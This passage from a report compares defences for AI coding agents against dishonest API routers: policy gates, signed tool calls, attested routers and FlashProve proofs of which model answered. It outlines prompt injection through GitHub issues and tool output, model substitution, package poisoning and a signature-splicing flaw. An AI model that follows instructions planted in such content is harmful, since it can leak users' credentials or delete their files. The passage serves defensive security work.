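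The gate prevents harm because it acts before the command runs. Screening prevents harm only if the agent stops and waits when an alarm is raised. The log helps only afterwards. If the programmer learns in June that her router was dishonest, she can use the log to find out which sessions went through the router and which passwords to change. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so the log needs very little storage. She should remove secrets from the entries before storing them, and keep the log where the router can't reach it.

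A gate can also let commands through by default because of how she installs it. In Claude Code, she could build one as a hook that runs before each tool call. If the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code falls back to its normal approval process, so the command runs if the session approves commands automatically. The hook therefore has to block anything it can't interpret, and she should test it with a command it ought to block.

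### Which failures each defence covers

The table compares the defences against five failures from earlier cases. The last column lists measures that would usually help more, or that work without the provider or router.

| Failure | Signed tool calls | Attested router | Policy gate | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A router alters a reply | Stop altered tool calls | Stops it on the attested link | Stops obvious downloads and packages | A direct connection to the provider |
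| A router substitutes another model | Expose another company's model, but may miss a cheaper one from the same company | Stops the router from changing the request | No effect | Repeated tests of the model |
| A thief takes a token from a broker | No effect | No effect | No effect | Narrow permissions and quick cancellation |
| Attackers poison a package | No effect | Helps only if the package is part of the enclave program | Stops unlisted packages, but not a bad version of a listed one | Lock files and cooldowns |
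| A tool returns hostile text | No effect | No effect | Stops some of the resulting commands | Narrow permissions and human approval |

The gap in the second row exists because sign-c leaves identifying fields out of the reply's signature and requires only one key pair per provider. The signature could still be valid if GPT-6 Luna answered in place of GPT-6 Astra, unless the signed request also specified the model's name. Liu and colleagues' own proposal for signed replies includes the name.

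The attested router partly protects against poisoned packages in software like LiteLLM. If attackers changed a package inside the enclave, the measurement would change and her laptop would not connect. As with a lock file, this doesn't help if she approved the program after the attackers poisoned it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed a particular message, not that the message is safe to act on. If hidden instructions in a GitHub issue led the model to issue a command that sent out her cloud credentials, the provider would sign the command because its model produced it, and the shim would accept it. The same would happen if, without any attack, the model mistakenly issued a command to delete the wrong folder.

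The signer can also be mistaken or dishonest. Flores acknowledges that a provider can sign a false model name, but argues that the customer then has lasting evidence of the false claim. That evidence would matter in a dispute if the customer could show by other means that a different model had answered.

EigenLabs, a small provider, already signs every reply from its EigenAI service. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, a successful check proves that the model, prompt and output are authentic, but it can't prove which model ran, because EigenLabs supplies the model's name itself. The signed message also joins the prompt and output without a separator, so someone could move the last sentence of the prompt to the start of the output and the signature would still be valid. The customer who wrote the prompt would notice, but an outsider shown the exchange might not. Flores's draft prevents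 such a move by including the reply's length in the signed message.

Proving which model generated a reply takes far more computing. In November 2026 Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a reply, without revealing the model's weights. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Producing proofs used 72 to 94 times as much GPU capacity as running the model normally.

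For an agent that calls its model 200 times in a session, the proofs would total almost 4 gigabytes and take nearly an hour to check. Many agents also send requests far longer than 1,024 tokens. Checking a random sample of replies would take less data and time. If a router replaced 5% of replies, checking 60 at random would catch at least one replacement about 95% of the time, as long as nobody could predict which replies the customer would check.

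FlashProve also requires a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the usual way matched that version's top choice at every token. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check, which proves less. Even a perfect proof would cover only the calculation, so a reply would pass even if the model had followed instructions from a hostile web page.

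### Whether the major providers sign replies

No major provider appears to sign its tool calls as of early December 2026. In April, Liu and colleagues found none that did. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its products, and the code's repository describes it as unmaintained research.

Anthropic's API attaches a field called "signature" to the model's reasoning, but tests in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* suggest that it isn't a digital signature. It seems to protect certain hidden fields from changes, while a router can still alter everything else.

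In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user proposed signed replies to stop routers from altering them. In *Feature request*, another user wanted to prove to an outsider that OpenAI's API had returned a particular text. The user explained that only the project that made the request can look up the response, so everyone else has to trust a copy or a screenshot.

Providers would benefit too. meawoppl (2026) argues that every major lab could sign its replies today with ordinary cryptography, and that nobody could then invent a quotation and attribute it to a model. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that verifiable replies can help developers detect tampering by insiders. In its post on FlashProve, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic mentions routing services that secretly substitute another model to save money.

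The providers haven't publicly explained why they don't sign replies, but there are some likely reasons. If a model gave dangerous advice in a signed reply, its provider couldn't deny that the reply was genuine. Signatures also make leaked private conversations harder to deny, which may worry customers more than providers. The provider would have to protect and replace its keys, and answer complaints whenever an honest router's reformatting broke a signature. It may also see little reason to make unauthorised resellers safer to use.

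Signing took about two milliseconds per reply in sign-c, so the added delay is a weak objection. Luo and colleagues suggest that providers put the signature in a separate response header, which existing software would ignore. A provider could then start by signing only tool calls, not text, which would avoid most of the difficulty over quotations and private conversations.
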